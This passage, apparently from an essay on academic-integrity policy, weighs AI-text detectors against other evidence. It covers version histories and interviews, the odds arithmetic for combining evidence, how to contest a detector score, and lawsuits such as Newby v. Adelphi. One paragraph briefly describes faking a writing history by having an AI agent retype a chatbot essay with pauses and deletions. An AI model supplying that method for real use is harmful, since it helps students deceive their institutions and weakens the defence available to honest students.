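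Knowledge of the course and the student can be good evidence. A committee can verify, for example, that an essay answers last year's question or contradicts what its author said in a seminar. But these facts come from outside the text, so they would be just as useful alongside a detector, and they don't make the lecturer's sense of style any more accurate.

Giving reasons helps the accused only if they can answer those reasons. Newby could answer the charge that he had used unassigned works, but not really the charge that the essay didn't sound like him.

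### Requiring evidence from outside the text

The remaining position is that neither a detector nor a reader is enough for a penalty. Its argument is:

1. A text can show at most where its wording came from, while most offences also depend on who had the ideas, what help the rules allowed and whether the author was honest about it.
2. Nobody has measured a judge's error rate on this particular author's writing.
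3. Drafts, notes and interviews can go wrong too, but mostly for reasons unrelated to style.
4. An institution can usually obtain such evidence without much trouble.

Therefore it should get some before penalising anyone.

The first premise seems right for most university rules. The Groningen student's earlier bibliography is a good example, because nobody could have told from the finished thesis when the invented sources were added. The second premise is true of everyone, but it matters much less for a student whose writing resembles the thousands of essays in the tests.

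The value of outside evidence depends on how it was gathered. Suppose a university announces at the start of term that everyone must write in an editor that saves each version. Suppose also that 90% of honest students can then produce a convincing history, compared with 20% of those who used AI. A missing history multiplies the odds of AI use by 8, and a convincing one divides them by 4.5. If the detector's flag had put the chance of AI use at 92%, the history would decide the case, because the chance rises to about 99% without one and drops to 71% with one.

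If the university asks for a version history only after accusing someone, perhaps 40% of honest students will have one. A missing history then raises the 92% only to about 94%. NeurIPS had this problem because its chairs' published policy asked authors to state how they had used AI but didn't mention keeping versions. Authors who had written offline or overwritten their files may have had nothing to send.

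A determined person can also fake a writing history by copying out a chatbot's essay by hand, or by having an AI agent type it over several evenings with pauses and deletions. If many cheats do this, a convincing history is no longer good evidence, and honest students lose their best defence. Innocent people with no records would still have to be cleared some other way.

An interview is harder to fake, because the author has to explain their argument and sources on the spot. But it again relies on the interviewer's clinical judgment. A student who used AI can study the essay beforehand, and an honest one may freeze or have forgotten a paper from three months ago. A disability that affects how someone writes can also affect how they talk under pressure, so the detector and the interviewer can both be wrong about the same person for the same reason. Asking every student in the class the same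 few questions, or at least some whom nobody suspects, would help the interviewer learn how honest authors answer.

If a university requires outside evidence, many people who used AI will escape a penalty because they will have left no such evidence and will deny everything. Defenders of the detector can fairly ask why a 99% probability isn't enough when courts convict people on less. The university can still act on the 99% without declaring the student dishonest. It can hold the interview, mark the work on what the student can explain, or have them write the next essay under supervision.

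### Contesting a score

An AI detector's score is harder to contest than a plagiarism report. The consultant Jonathan Bailey says in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit* that someone reading a plagiarism report can see how the program reached its conclusion and check it, but that AI detectors are "black boxes".

The accused can still challenge whether the score applies to them, as a driver can question a breath test by asking when someone last calibrated the device. To do that, they need:

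- the exact file that the detector scored, since stray page headers or formatting codes can change the verdict
- the detector's name and version, its threshold, and how the institution treats labels such as "mixed"
- the false positive rate on texts of the same kind and length, and the number of human texts behind it

Newby's family submitted the two 0% scores that Adelphi ignored. If each program gives a "human" verdict to 95% of human texts and 40% of AI texts, each score divides the odds of AI authorship by about 2.4. If the three detectors' errors are also independent, the two scores together lower the highest probability of AI authorship that a Turnitin flag can support from 92% to about 66%. The scores would be weaker evidence if the family had tried six programs and reported only the two most favourable results. A university could prevent such selective reporting by naming a second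 detector in its rules.

An author's own earlier writing is also useful. If the detector flags essays that a student wrote in a supervised exam, its flag on the disputed essay is very weak evidence. A lack of flags on supervised essays is less informative, because even if the detector flags none of ten, its false positive rate for that student could still be 26%. Such a result therefore can't confirm the accusation.

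None of this helps if nobody reads the student's response. After the finding against Newby, his lecturer wrote to him that "it seems like their system defaults you as responsible" unless he contested it again. The official who had made the finding then turned down his appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, advises private schools in California to give students notice of the charge, a chance to respond, and an appeal to someone who had no part in the original decision.

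Students can sometimes get a penalty overturned without going to court. In *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, Wallace (2026) describes a University of Houston-Downtown student who got an F after being accused of submitting AI-generated work and had it overturned on appeal. Students who do sue may have to make the accusation public. According to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), a University of Michigan student suing over such a penalty can't do so as a Jane Doe, so she has to link her name publicly to the accusation in order to clear it.
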